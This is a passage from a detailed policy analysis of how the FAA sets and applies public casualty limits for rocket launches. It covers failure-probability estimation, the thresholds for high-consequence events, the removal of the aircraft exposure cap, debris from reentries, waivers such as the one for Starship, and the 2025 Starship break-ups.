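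The midpoint is a convention that the guide describes as reasonable and consistent with current practice, not a value derived from a theory of how rockets fail. Under the method, analysts could also use a Bayesian estimate, which starts from an assumption about the failure probability and updates it with each flight. If every failure probability is treated as equally likely beforehand, the estimate after two successes is 0.25.

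The derivation also explains the FAA's statement that there is about a 20% chance that the true probability is at least double the estimate. When a rocket has never failed, the upper limit is always twice the estimate, and an 80% limit leaves a 20% chance that the true probability is above it. The same 20% applies after eight flights without a failure, when the estimate is 0.09 and the upper limit is 0.18. More flights without a failure lower both numbers, but the estimate remains just as uncertain relative to its size.

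The chance that a particular rocket is that bad depends on what one assumes about new rockets in general, so neither this 20% nor the rule of three gives it. Under the assumption behind the Bayesian estimate, that chance is about 9% after two clean flights.

A more serious weakness of the old method was that the estimated failure probability of a new developer's rocket could fall from 0.86 to 0.28 after two successes, because the analyst then stopped using the record of similar rockets. A single number also didn't show differences in the evidence. A rocket with two failures in eight flights also got 0.28, although its range was narrower, from 0.10 to 0.46. Independent reviewers found the approach valid given the practical constraints. They acknowledged that parts of it did not follow classical statistics, but said the data were too scarce for any method to do so fully.

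### The 2025 draft guidance

The draft guidance from August 2025 would keep the record of similar rockets in the calculation for longer. The FAA writes that the old table is "not a preferred method" because it ignores what is already known about the vehicle or operator. Operators would normally start with an estimate based on similar rockets and update it after each flight of their own. They could stop using the other rockets' record once their own was long enough to show a clear difference.

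The difficulty is deciding which rockets are similar. The draft suggests comparing the vehicles' designs, how thoroughly they were tested, and the developers' experience. It notes that companies that expect to learn from early failures tend to have more of them, and that actual reliability is typically far below the target until a system is very mature. An operator can weight each earlier flight between zero and one by its similarity.

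The draft illustrates the choice with the first two flights of new rockets from new operators. It divides these flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new.

| Group | Failures | Successes | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flights | 19 | 48 | 28% |
| "High" | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| "Medium" | 4 | 23 | 15% |
| "Low" | 5 | 21 | 19% |

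The "low" group failed slightly more often than the "medium" group, and the FAA concludes that the data do not justify separating them. The "high" group is clearly different.

The choice of group can change the estimate greatly. If the analyst gives every flight in the chosen group full weight, the draft's statistical method gives a rocket with two flights and no failures a failure probability of 0.28 with all 67 flights, 0.62 with the "high" group, and 0.17 with the other two groups combined. Lower weights would bring these figures closer together, but someone has to choose the weights too. The new approach uses more evidence than the old one and makes the assumptions easier to see, but it still requires judgment.

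The draft also includes a check for estimates that are too low. After a failure, the operator counts the flights since the previous failure and reviews its method if the number is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × P), where P is the predicted failure probability. For a rocket with a predicted failure probability of 8%, two failures within eight flights of each other would trigger a review. Even if the prediction were exactly right, nearly half of all failures would trigger a review by chance, so a single review is weak evidence that the estimate was wrong.

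The FAA does not appear to have issued a final version of the advisory circular. Its Federal Register notice, *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025), invited comments until September 24, 2025. By October 1 the draft was no longer on the agency's page of open drafts, *Commercial Space Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, and in April 2026 the circular was not on the list of issued guidance, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*. The requirement in Part 450 applies whether or not the circular is final, and operators may propose other methods.

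### Uncertainty in the finished estimate

A long flight record helps less than one might expect. Estimates of the Delta II's failure probability range from under 2% to over 4%. The 2025 draft would narrow that range by making the vehicle's own failure rate the normal minimum for a prediction. That rate was 4.0% for the Delta II, so an estimate under 2% would need a special justification.

Analysts also disagree about the risk of the same flight. For the third Falcon 9 mission, the methods of the two main federal launch ranges gave failure probabilities that differed by about 40% for the part of the flight over Europe and Asia. The FAA considered the methods equally valid, so the choice of method alone would change the calculated risk for that part of the flight by about 40%.

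The other inputs are uncertain too. The FAA lists the effect of wind on irregular fragments, the force of exploding propellant, the protection that buildings give, and the number of people present. These errors multiply, so if four independent inputs could each be wrong by a factor of two, the result would typically be wrong by a factor of four, or by a factor of 16 if all four were wrong in the same direction.

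### The dispute over significant figures

In 2016 the FAA used this uncertainty to justify rounding results to one significant figure, which lets a launch pass with up to 149 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties. The consultancy ACTA saw this as a 50% increase in the limit and called the difference between 100 and 149 × 10⁻⁶ "real and significant".

The FAA replied that the calculation could not support such a distinction. A standard analysis gives a single E_C, but other plausible inputs would give different, equally valid values. The agency pointed out that ACTA itself had built a tool to calculate this spread. The FAA considered the uncertainty in the failure probability alone enough to make a second significant digit meaningless for any commercial launch.

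ACTA proposed two ways to keep the rounding from loosening the limit. The FAA could set the limit at 9 × 10⁻⁵, so that results up to 95 × 10⁻⁶ would pass. Or it could apply the limit to the logarithm of E_C, which would put the cutoff within about 12% of 100 × 10⁻⁶. The FAA rejected both because they would still imply more precision than the calculation has.

The FAA is right about a single launch. Two competent teams could easily calculate 100 × 10⁻⁶ and 149 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties for the same flight, as the Falcon 9 case shows, and nobody could tell which estimate was closer to the truth.

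But this doesn't justify putting the cutoff at 149 × 10⁻⁶. The regulator has to treat results on either side of any cutoff differently. The FAA now accepts 149 × 10⁻⁶ and rejects 151 × 10⁻⁶, and the calculation isn't precise enough to distinguish those either. Rounding to one significant figure also expresses uncertainty unevenly. Results of 94 and 96 × 10⁻⁶ differ by only 2% but round to different values, while 96 and 149 × 10⁻⁶ differ by 55% but round to the same value.

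ACTA is right about the effect on many launches. If the estimates are correct on average, 1,000 launches at 149 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties each would cause 0.149 casualties, compared with 0.1 at 100 × 10⁻⁶. An operator near the limit may also be able to choose the valid method that gives the lowest number, and a higher cutoff gives it more room to do so. The practical effect is small, at most about one additional casualty in 20,000 launches, and flights well below the limit are unaffected. Still, the FAA could have written 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ into the rule and defended that number.

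A regulator could also apply the limit to the upper end of the range, so that uncertainty counts against the operator. The operator of a rocket with two clean flights would then have to assume a failure probability of 0.55 instead of 0.28, and could expose only about half as many people. This would better protect the public against optimistic estimates, but it would restrict new companies most, because their rockets have the shortest records.

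### The validity requirement

Part 450 sets a standard, in section 450.101(g), for any analysis that an operator uses to show that it meets the limits, but it does not prescribe one model. The analysis must use accurate data and established science, and be statistically sound. Its results must be consistent with, or more conservative than, those available from earlier mishaps, tests or other valid benchmarks, such as more detailed methods.

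The 2025 draft gives an example of what "more conservative" can mean. Suppose the data suggest that a rocket's failures are split evenly between its first and second stages, give or take ten percentage points. A launch from Vandenberg in California exposes more people during the first stage, so the operator should assume that 60% of failures happen then. If the same rocket launches from Cape Canaveral in Florida, the second stage exposes more people, so the operator should assign 60% of failures to that stage.

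After each flight, operators must also compare their assumptions with the data and resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again. If a rocket breaks up, for example, they can compare the debris found with the fragments and landing area they predicted.

These comparisons test the steps of the calculation separately. Nobody can check the final casualty estimate this way, because a launch that meets the limit will almost never hurt anyone. The FAA therefore has to judge whether each benchmark is similar enough to the planned flight, and applicants must explain how comparable the conditions are.

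## Limiting mass-casualty accidents and total exposure

A limit on expected casualties per launch treats one casualty in each of 100 accidents the same as 100 casualties in one accident, and it doesn't limit the total from many launches. Part 450 has a separate rule on how much harm a failure may do, which addresses severe accidents, but it doesn't limit total casualties across launches. In June 2026, the FAA also dropped a yearly cap on the number of aircraft exposed to launch debris.

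### Conditional expected casualties

Suppose one launch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that injures one person, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an accident that injures 100. Both have an E_C of 1 × 10⁻⁴, so both meet the limit.

If every injury matters equally, the two launches are equally bad, and a rule aimed at large accidents may divert effort from more common small ones. But a single accident with 100 victims could ground the whole industry. An underestimated probability is also harder to notice when the accident is very rare. If both accidents were ten times as likely as predicted, the small one would happen about once in 1,000 launches and the large one about once in 100,000.

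Under eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, an operator must therefore also protect the public against a "high consequence event". For each phase of flight, it has three options:

1. Use flight abort, which means deliberately ending a flight that goes wrong.
2. Show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 1 × 10⁻³ conditional expected casualties.
3. Show that the vehicle is reliable enough in that phase, by a standard that the FAA accepts.

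Conditional expected casualties are the average number of casualties if a given failure happens. The analyst calculates them as for E_C but sets the probability of the failure to one. Wilde (2019) points out in *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort* that this leaves out what is usually the most uncertain input. The rule counts only people in areas the operator does not control.

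The operator has to test each type of failure in each "significant period of flight", and averaging over a long period can hide a brief danger. Suppose a failure would cause 0.05 casualties during the two seconds when debris could reach a city, and none during the other 98 seconds of the period. If the failure is equally likely at any moment, the average over the period is 0.001, which passes. The FAA's 2019 proposal for the rule would have prevented this by requiring a separate calculation for every second of flight.

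The standard for the abort system depends on the result.

| Conditional expected casualties | What the operator needs | Abort system reliability in the 2019 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 × 10⁻³ | Nothing more under this rule | None |
| Between 1 × 10⁻³ and 1 × 10⁻² | Flight abort or demonstrated reliability | 0.975 |
| Above 1 × 10⁻² | Flight abort with a system that meets a stricter standard, or demonstrated reliability | 0.999 |

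The proposal required 95% confidence in both reliability figures. By the rule of three, an operator relying only on testing would need about 120 tests without a failure to show 0.975, and about 3,000 to show 0.999. The proposal also included design and analysis requirements.

Traditionally, a safety officer followed the rocket on a map and sent a destruct command if it crossed a line drawn in advance. A computer can now make that decision. Destroying the rocket in the air disperses its propellant before it can explode on the ground.

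Few vehicles are likely to qualify through demonstrated reliability. Wilde's example of one that could is the airliner that carries the Pegasus rocket to its drop point. US airlines had about three accidents per ten million departures between 1984 and 2013, while even the most reliable rockets fail on about 1% of flights.

### Applying the rule to the worked example

The launch in the earlier worked example met the collective limit with an E_C of 4 × 10⁻⁵, but a failure would cause 0.002 expected casualties, twice the conditional threshold. The operator therefore needs an abort system, demonstrated reliability or a different flight plan.

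Making the rocket ten times more reliable would cut E_C to 4 × 10⁻⁶ but leave the conditional figure at 0.002. Flying over a region with 5 people per square kilometer instead of 10 would reduce the conditional figure to 0.001, which passes. Over a region with 100 people per square kilometer, it would be 0.02, and the abort system would have to meet the stricter standard.

For a launch with a single dangerous failure, the conditional threshold is tighter than the collective limit when the probability of that failure is below 10%. The threshold therefore matters most for reliable rockets, which could otherwise meet the collective limit while flying over many people.

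A flight that exceeds 1 × 10⁻³ can still be allowed, but the operator must use flight abort and keep conditional expected casualties from off-course failures at or below 0.01, ten times the level that triggered the requirement. An abort may not help when a rocket is already passing over land far from the launch site, because the debris will fall on that land anyway. Wilde notes that it can even increase the risk. The rules therefore direct operators to avoid aborts that would raise the collective risk.

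Sometimes a design change works better than an abort. SpaceX deliberately built a weak spot into the heat shield of its Dragon capsule. If a launch failed late in the flight, the capsule would break up on the way down instead of reaching the ground intact with full propellant tanks.

### The reasons for the thresholds

Wilde defends the 0.01 launch threshold partly by a comparison with explosives safety. US safety standards keep the public far enough from stored explosives that an accidental blast would produce at most one dangerous fragment per 600 square feet. A person takes up about 6 square feet, so anyone at that distance would have about a 1% chance of being hit. That figure matches the launch threshold, but it is the risk to one person, while the threshold covers everyone exposed.

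Wilde also uses aviation accidents as a comparison. Fatal crashes of US civil aircraft killed an average of 0.02 people on the ground, and those of small private aircraft killed 0.01. Airline accidents, however, killed an average of 0.9, so a comparison with airliners alone would support a threshold 90 times higher. Wilde adds that the FAA had already used 0.01 when it granted a waiver for a returning Falcon 9 booster, but gives no separate argument for the lower threshold of 1 × 10⁻³.

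An earlier FAA rule was stricter with "unproven" reusable vehicles and limited their conditional expected casualties to 1 × 10⁻⁴. The agency reasoned that because nobody knew how often such vehicles would fail, it should control the consequences of failure instead. The same reasoning could apply to an AI system with an unknown failure rate, provided someone can estimate or limit the harm from a failure.

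### Frequency-severity curves

Conditional expected casualties are still an average. If a failure has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring 100 people and otherwise hurts nobody, the average is 0.001 and the launch passes.

A frequency-severity curve would reveal this case, because it shows the probability of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. A regulator could set a limit at each level, such as 1 × 10⁻⁴ for one or more casualties and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for ten or more. Under these invented limits, the allowed probability falls by a factor of 100 when the number of casualties rises by a factor of ten. The older measure, E_C, can still be calculated from the curve by adding up the probabilities at every level.

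Wilde illustrates such curves with the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up over Texas in 2003. Searchers recovered about 90,000 pieces. Nobody on the ground was hurt, and a study for the accident investigators found that this was the most likely outcome, although some people called it a miracle. The debris fell on an area with about 85 inhabitants per square mile. The chance of at least one casualty was about one in five, and the chance of two or more was about a tenth of that.

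The study also estimated that if Columbia had come down one orbit later and its debris had fallen on Houston, the chance of at least one casualty would have been between 89% and 98%. The gap between that chance and the chance of three or more casualties would also have been much smaller than in the actual accident.

A regulator that uses a curve as a legal limit has to justify many numbers instead of one. The far end of the curve also depends on the rarest accidents, for which the estimates are least reliable.

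### The November 2026 proposals

The three FAA proposals of November 9, 2026 all concern the rule on severe accidents and are open for comment until December 9.

One proposed change concerns vehicles that fall from orbit through natural drag, with nobody controlling where they land. According to Jspace News, the FAA considers that flight abort does not apply to these vehicles and that none is close to reliable enough, so their operators have to calculate conditional expected casualties. Under the proposal, an operator could instead show that the vehicle would break up enough to rule out a single event expected to cause several casualties. The FAA argues that the debris spreads over a very large and probably thinly populated area, so separate pieces are unlikely to injure several people. It expects the change to save each applicant about 60 hours of work, worth $5,777.

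The Columbia study and an Aerospace Corporation study cited by Wilde both support this argument where the land is thinly populated. The Aerospace study found that a reentry was very unlikely to injure several people unless it produced pieces at least 25 feet across. But it predicted several casualties if the debris fell in one of the most densely populated areas. An operator that can't control where debris lands can't prevent it from falling in such an area, though it can show that this is improbable.

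Another proposal would let operators turn flight abort off for one phase of flight and on again for a later one. At present, an operator can stop using flight abort to protect against severe accidents only if it would no longer materially reduce the risk during the rest of the flight and no key safety events remain. The proposal would apply those conditions to each phase separately. This could prevent pointless aborts, but safety in the later phase would depend on the system turning back on correctly.

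The remaining proposal concerns the 0.01 limit for off-course failures. Some applicants have calculated one figure for flights that the system aborts and another for flights that stray without being aborted, while others have calculated only one of the two. The FAA says its guidance did not end the confusion, and it now proposes to require a single average of both outcomes.

A single figure would be clearer, but it could hide a severe outcome. Suppose the abort system works 99% of the time, and the debris then causes 0.005 expected casualties. In the other 1% of cases, the rocket strays and causes 0.4. The probability-weighted average is about 0.009, which is under the limit, but the figure for the stray flight alone is 40 times the limit. The change would also save little money, with the FAA estimating savings of $1,347 per operator.

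### The total over many launches

A per-launch limit allows more total harm as the number of launches grows. *FAA Examining 11 Rules to Streamline Commercial Space Activity* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA licensed 217 operations in 2025 and aims to make 10,000 a year possible by 2035. *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too* (Johnson, 2026) criticizes the agency for forecasts ranging from 500 to 10,000 launches a year.

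The table shows the results if every operation were exactly at the collective limit.

| Operations per year | Expected casualties per year | Average time between casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | 0.022 | 46 years |
| 500 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 year |

These totals would be lower if the risk from each operation were well below the limit. Still, the FAA would have to cut the limit to about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per operation to keep the permitted total at its 2025 level with 10,000 operations a year. Wilde wrote in 2019 that the agency would periodically review its limits in light of how often rockets fly. The FAA also plans a broader overhaul of its licensing rules in 2027, according to *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026).

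A regulator could lower the limit per launch as traffic grows, or set an annual total and divide it among operators. Either way, one company's permitted risk would depend on how often its competitors fly. With an annual total, someone would also have to decide who may launch when little of it is left. Until 2026, the FAA had an annual cap of this kind for aircraft.

### The limit for aircraft

The collective limit for launches excludes people in aircraft. Instead, the operator must establish hazard areas so that the probability of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft does not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁶. This limit applies to each aircraft, regardless of how many people are on board.

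The FAA's air traffic organization normally applies a stricter standard, which limits the chance of a fatal accident from any one hazard to 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight or flight hour. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because this one covers deaths and the other covers dangerous impacts. To reconcile them, the FAA developed a special policy, set out in Order JO 1000.45, *Application of the Acceptable Level of Risk to Space Missions* (2024). The policy raised the permitted risk of a fatal accident near a launch to 1 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, 100 times the normal standard, but limited how many flights could be exposed.

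The FAA draws risk contours around the rocket's path, each joining points where an aircraft would face the same probability of a dangerous impact. Uninvolved aircraft may not enter the area inside the 10⁻⁶ contour. Between the 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ contours, they may fly under certain conditions. For example, they may have to cross the rocket's path at an angle of at least 30 degrees, or controllers may need a debris procedure ready. Outside the 10⁻⁷ contour, they may fly without conditions, but every flight inside the 10⁻⁸ contour counted toward the annual cap.

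The cap was 6,412 exposed flights in any 12 months. The FAA started from the goal of 95% confidence that falling debris would cause no fatal aircraft accident in 80 years, roughly a human lifetime. The number follows in three steps:

1. If r is the expected number of fatal accidents per year, the chance of none in 80 years is e^(−80r).
2. Setting this chance to 0.95 gives 80r = 0.0513, so r = 0.000641. That is one accident per 1,560 years.
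3. If each exposed flight has a 1 × 10⁻⁷ chance of a fatal accident, 6,412 flights a year produce that rate.

"Confidence" here means the probability that no accident happens if the estimated risks are correct, which differs from its meaning in the rule of three. It does not allow for errors in those estimates. But the calculation assumes every flight carried the maximum permitted risk, and many flights that counted toward the cap would have carried much less, so the cap was cautious if the launch models are right.

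### The removal of the cap

The FAA's Executive Safety Council removed the cap in a memo dated June 8, 2026, according to *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026). The most dangerous airspace remains closed. The 2024 order had said that the policy's conditions "cannot be applied piecemeal" and that controllers had to apply all of them or not use the policy.

The cap would have become very hard to stay under as launches increased. Spread evenly over 217 operations, it allowed about 30 exposed flights per operation. With 10,000 operations, it would allow fewer than one, so controllers would have to keep almost all aircraft out of a much larger area each time. The additional diversions and delays would bring costs and some risks.

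Without the cap, nothing in the policy keeps the total risk at the level the FAA had chosen. If ten times as many flights were exposed, each at the maximum risk, the chance of 80 years without a fatal accident would fall from 95% to about 60%. The FAA could instead have raised the cap and stated what total risk it would now accept. A cap on total exposure restricts an industry only once the industry has grown, and by then companies have more to gain from removing the cap.

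Controllers can still respond after a rocket fails. The FAA's *Debris Response Areas* says the agency can order aircraft to leave the affected airspace and hold others on the ground once it confirms a malfunction that could endanger aircraft. The FAA generally does not use these procedures outside US airspace, and The Air Current reports that it does not issue debris response areas over oceans or where there is no radar. Rockets launched from the coast spend much of their flight over such areas. In January 2026, the FAA's *Airspace Management Considerations for Space Launch Activities* also alerted airlines and pilots to possible "catastrophic failures resulting in debris fields".

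### Falling rocket stages and satellites

Rocket stages and satellites left in orbit can fall years after launch, and nobody controls where the surviving pieces land. *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries* argues that a threshold for each object ignores the growing number of objects. The same objection applies to satellite constellations, which consist of hundreds or thousands of satellites that operators regularly replace.

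The FAA's 2023 report to Congress, *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations*, estimated that falling satellites could kill someone every two years by 2035, according to Behind the Black's *SpaceX blasts FAA for claiming falling satellites could by 2035 kill someone*. If 5,000 satellites reentered each year, each with 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties, together they would be expected to cause one casualty every two years, even though each satellite met the usual threshold.

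SpaceX, which operates the largest constellation, rejected the estimate in a letter from its principal engineer David Goldstein, who wrote that the report relied on "deeply flawed analysis", as Legal Insurrection's *SpaceX Blasts FAA Report Assessing Dangers of Falling Space Debris from Satellites* reports. Any such estimate depends heavily on how much of a satellite survives the fall. For Columbia, the expected casualties were 0.14 if 38% of the shuttle's weight reached the ground and 0.36 if all of it did. A satellite designed to burn up completely would cause almost no casualties. The company that built the satellite knows most about how much would survive, but it has an interest in a low estimate, so a regulator would need test data or recovered debris to check that estimate.

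The report's estimate for aircraft was based on the cautious assumption that any fragment able to injure or kill a person on the ground could also bring down a plane. The estimate would be too high if aircraft could survive some of those impacts.

The FAA's proposed rule *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2023) would have required companies to dispose of abandoned rocket stages and other launch debris within 25 years, by bringing them down through the atmosphere or moving them to an acceptable disposal orbit. Its main aim was to limit the growth of debris in space. The effect on people below would have depended on whether companies steered the stages toward empty ocean or let them fall at random.

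The FAA withdrew the proposal on January 15, 2026. PRIA's *FAA Pulls Plug on Rocket Trash Rule* (2026) counts 40 public comments, including six about the cost of removing debris and seven about whether the FAA had the authority to require it. According to FOD News' *FAA Kills Proposed Rule Requiring Rocket Upper Stages to Deorbit*, the agency said the plan "requires further study", and it may propose another rule later. Doubts about the FAA's authority would also matter for any limit on total risk, because its powers center on licensing individual launches and reentries, while much of this risk comes from objects that stay in orbit long after launch.

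## Applying the launch limit: waivers, accidents and the safety record

A company whose planned launch exceeds the casualty limit can change the flight, wait for better conditions or ask the FAA for a waiver. The FAA has usually justified its waivers by pointing to risks the government had already accepted for other flights. It is confident in those flights partly because they hurt nobody, which is weak evidence when the expected harm is so small.

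### The legal tests for a waiver

Federal law lets the FAA waive a license requirement if the waiver meets three conditions:

1. It will not jeopardize public health and safety or the safety of property.
2. It will not jeopardize US national security or foreign policy interests.
3. It is in the public interest.

The operator must normally apply for a waiver at least 60 days ahead and explain which rule it wants to depart from, how far and why. The conditions for a waiver include no numbers, so the FAA decides in each case how far a launch may exceed the limit. The public interest condition is easy to meet because the law also requires the FAA to promote the launch industry, and in practice most of the argument is about safety.

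| Flight | Limit that the FAA waived | Risk that it allowed instead | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Falcon 9 version, 2013 | 30 × 10⁻⁶ for blast | 100 × 10⁻⁶ for all hazards | Air Force limit |
| Orion test flight, 2014 | 30 × 10⁻⁶ for debris | 218 × 10⁻⁶ for debris | Space Shuttle and a Titan launch |
| Falcon 9 return to the launch site, 2015 | 30 × 10⁻⁶ for debris | 100 × 10⁻⁶ for all hazards | Air Force limit |
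| Starship test flights, from 2024 | 100 × 10⁻⁶ for the whole flight | 200 × 10⁻⁶ for the whole flight | An orbital flight with a separate reentry |

### The waivers of 2013 to 2015

In 2013 SpaceX wanted to make the first flight of a larger Falcon 9 rocket from Vandenberg in California. A layer of warm air often lies above the base and reflects shock waves back to the ground, where they can break windows. The Air Force put the new rocket's failure probability at nearly 50%. According to the FAA's *Waiver to Space Exploration Technologies Corporation of Acceptable Risk Limit for Launch* (2013), there was virtually no chance that daytime weather in September would keep the blast risk under 30 × 10⁻⁶. The FAA let the blast risk exceed that figure if the total risk from all hazards stayed within 100 × 10⁻⁶, a condition SpaceX could meet about 40% of the time that month.

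The waiver for Orion, a NASA capsule that flew without a crew in 2014, went further. The FAA first allowed a risk of 165 × 10⁻⁶. In November the companies changed the rocket's path and asked for 208 × 10⁻⁶. The FAA calculated the risk as 218 × 10⁻⁶ and approved that figure on November 26, five days after the last request. Its *Office of Commercial Space Transportation; Amended Waiver for Launch and Mission Risk* (2014) cites the Space Shuttle's launch criterion of 200 × 10⁻⁶ and a 2005 Titan launch for which the Air Force accepted between 145 and 317 × 10⁻⁶. It adds that the government had taken such risks "without negative consequences for safety". But a launch at 317 × 10⁻⁶ has at least a 99.96% chance of hurting nobody, so the Titan launch's success shows only that the Air Force was willing to take the risk.

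The FAA later indicated that the figure of 218 × 10⁻⁶ was also wrong. In 2014 the agency wrote that its rules required it to include the uncontrolled fall of the rocket's upper stage after the stage reached orbit. In a footnote to its 2016 rule, the FAA said that it had "improperly accounted for" planned impacts after orbit was reached, but it gave no corrected total. The risk estimate for a flight can therefore change substantially depending on when the flight legally ends.

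In December 2015 SpaceX planned to land a Falcon 9 first stage at Cape Canaveral, which no orbital rocket had done before. The Air Force estimated 118 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties with the usual daytime population on the base. Sending away visitors, press and non-essential staff reduced the estimate to 86 × 10⁻⁶, most of it from the returning stage. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016) states that such precise estimates imply "better accuracy than actually exists", but uses them to show where the risk comes from. The agency signed the waiver the day before the planned launch.

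The 2013 and 2015 flights would meet today's combined limit without a waiver, and both waivers kept the risk within a limit that other agencies already used. Still, waivers tend to build on earlier ones. In the 2013 notice, the FAA cited a 2012 waiver. In the 2015 notice, it cited the same waiver and a higher limit that it had proposed but not yet adopted. There was at least a ceiling. In 2016 the FAA pointed out that it had never granted a waiver for a commercial flight with a higher risk than the government had accepted for its own flights.

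### The Starship waiver of 2024

SpaceX's Starship is a rocket more than 400 feet tall, with a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage also called Starship. On early test flights from Texas, the upper stage shut off its engines just short of orbit, so it would fall into the Indian Ocean even if nothing worked afterwards. The FAA classed these flights as suborbital. A suborbital flight has one limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ from liftoff to final impact, while an orbital mission has separate limits of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for launch and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for reentry.

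In April 2024 SpaceX also asked for two limits, and the FAA agreed on July 31. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) allows 1 × 10⁻⁴ from liftoff until the upper stage first shuts off its engines, and another 1 × 10⁻⁴ from then until it lands or hits the ocean, for a total of up to 2 × 10⁻⁴. The waiver covers every flight from the fifth onward that follows such a path and, on its normal trajectory, keeps predicted debris within open areas of the Indian Ocean.

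The Starship flights fit neither the FAA's definition of suborbital nor its definition of orbital. A path is suborbital if the point where the vehicle would land without engines or air resistance never leaves the Earth's surface, but Starship's leaves it for a few seconds. A path is orbital only if its lowest point is at least 70 nautical miles up, and Starship's is lower. The FAA concluded that the path was closer to orbital and should have the same limits as an orbital one.

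Its safety argument was that these flights were less dangerous than orbital ones. A ship that loses control in orbit eventually comes down at random, possibly over a city. The FAA calculated that a random Starship reentry would carry a risk of 0.004 to 0.005 expected casualties, 40 to 50 times the collective limit. If that is the risk once a random reentry happens, and one orbital flight in ten ended in one, random reentry alone would account for at least 4 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per flight on average, twice the total that the waiver allows.

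The licensing rules also gave SpaceX no credit for avoiding that danger. The FAA had explained in 2016 that Congress lets it license only purposeful reentries, so it may not count the chance that a vehicle fails in orbit and falls at random. The consultancy ACTA had objected that separate limits for launch and reentry would ignore this risk. SpaceX could have sent Starship to orbit and received two limits, neither of which counted the greatest danger, so refusing the waiver would have held the company to a stricter standard for choosing the safer path.

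But the FAA had considered separate limits for suborbital flights in the same rulemaking and rejected them. Sierra Nevada had argued that launch and reentry required independent decisions. The FAA sided with another company, XCOR, because nothing happens between the launch and reentry of a suborbital flight, and because the reentry is physically inevitable. The same was true of Starship's test flights, and the inevitable reentry made them safer than going to orbit. The operator of an orbiting vehicle checks its condition before bringing it down, which gives some reason to treat the reentry as a separate operation with its own limit, but Starship's test flights had no opportunity for such a check.

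NASA, which plans to land astronauts on the Moon with Starship, wrote to the FAA in June 2024 about the importance of rapid test flights. The FAA cited the letter as its reason for finding the waiver in the public interest. The notice doesn't give the estimated risk of either phase, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the second limit the flights needed or what it would have taken to stay within a single limit.

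The FAA had good reasons to prefer this path, but they don't show that a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁴ was acceptable. It compared the path with an orbital Starship flight, whose full risk could have been far above that figure. The agency could have approved the path and kept the single limit. The additional danger is small, since 25 flights a year that each used the whole extra allowance would cause about one more casualty in 400 years. But the same method would let a regulator double the permitted risk of other operations by dividing each into two, without changing the number in the rule.

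### Which waivers the FAA publishes

The public will see fewer of these decisions in future. Under the FAA's *United States Department of Transportation Policy Statement* (2026), in effect since May 11, the agency publishes only approved waivers that set a precedent, meaning that it has not waived the rule before or has accepted a substantially new reason for doing so. It posts these waivers on its website and normally no longer prints them in the Federal Register. If a waiver contains proprietary information, the FAA publishes a summary.

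The FAA argues that a single archive is easier to find and will help companies write better applications. But the archive would omit a second company that received the Starship terms for the same reasons, and any company whose request the FAA refused. People outside the agency could then not count how many flights exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴, and they would need that number to judge whether the limit still restricts launches.

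### The Starship break-ups of 2025

Starship's seventh test flight exploded on January 16, 2025, more than eight minutes after liftoff. The upper stage was still climbing, so the launch limit applied, which the waiver had left at 1 × 10⁻⁴. Debris came down over an area nearly the size of New Jersey. Some landed on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, and damaged a car, but nobody was hurt.

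Neither the FAA nor SpaceX appears to have published a casualty estimate for the flight. Kelvin Coleman, who led the FAA's commercial space office at the time, told ProPublica that the risk from the 2025 mishaps "was within the acceptable limits of our regulations". The FAA did publish a 2022 air traffic forecast, in which it expected "minor or minimal" effects on US airspace, comparable to those of bad weather.

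Coleman may be right about the limits, partly because the collective limit leaves out people in aircraft, who were in the most obvious danger. At least 11 planes were inside the area that the FAA closed after the explosion. They left within 15 minutes, but the closure lasted about 86 minutes, and other planes ran low on fuel while they waited. FAA records reviewed by The Wall Street Journal show that three flights with about 450 people on board crossed the closed area, two of them after declaring fuel emergencies. Elsewhere, a controller had to step in when two planes came too close.

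The same records show that SpaceX did not immediately report the explosion on the FAA's hotline, and that controllers in Miami first heard of it from pilots. The FAA activated the closure four minutes after the ship stopped sending data. SpaceX confirmed the break-up 15 minutes later. The planned closure covered only US airspace with radar, although debris could also fall in foreign airspace next to it.

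SpaceX denies that any aircraft was at risk. After the flight, it said surviving debris would have fallen in "the designated hazard area", according to Scientific American's *SpaceX Starship Explosion Likely Caused by Propellant Leak, Elon Musk Says*. But the FAA uses a debris response area for failures outside the zones it closed before launch, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX successfully catches Super Heavy booster, loses Starship upper stage* (2025). SpaceX later said any debris stayed within response areas coordinated in advance, according to FLYING. Planes were still flying in the response area when the ship exploded. Iberia, whose jet was one of the three, said all the debris had fallen by the time it crossed.

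A company may fly again before the investigation ends if it shows that the accident did not endanger the public (Fortune, 2025). The FAA cleared the next Starship flight on these terms in February, then changed its precautions from flight to flight.

| Flight | FAA precautions for aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 7, January 2025 | Response areas that crews learned of only after the explosion | At least 11 planes in the closed area, and three crossings by planes short of fuel |
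| Flight 8, March 2025 | Larger response areas, announced 100 minutes before launch, with the gap closed | Upper stage exploded, 28 planes diverted, 40 held and 171 departures delayed |
| Flight 9, May 2025 | Airspace closed in advance for 1,600 nautical miles, at a quieter time of day | Both stages lost, one plane diverted and one held |

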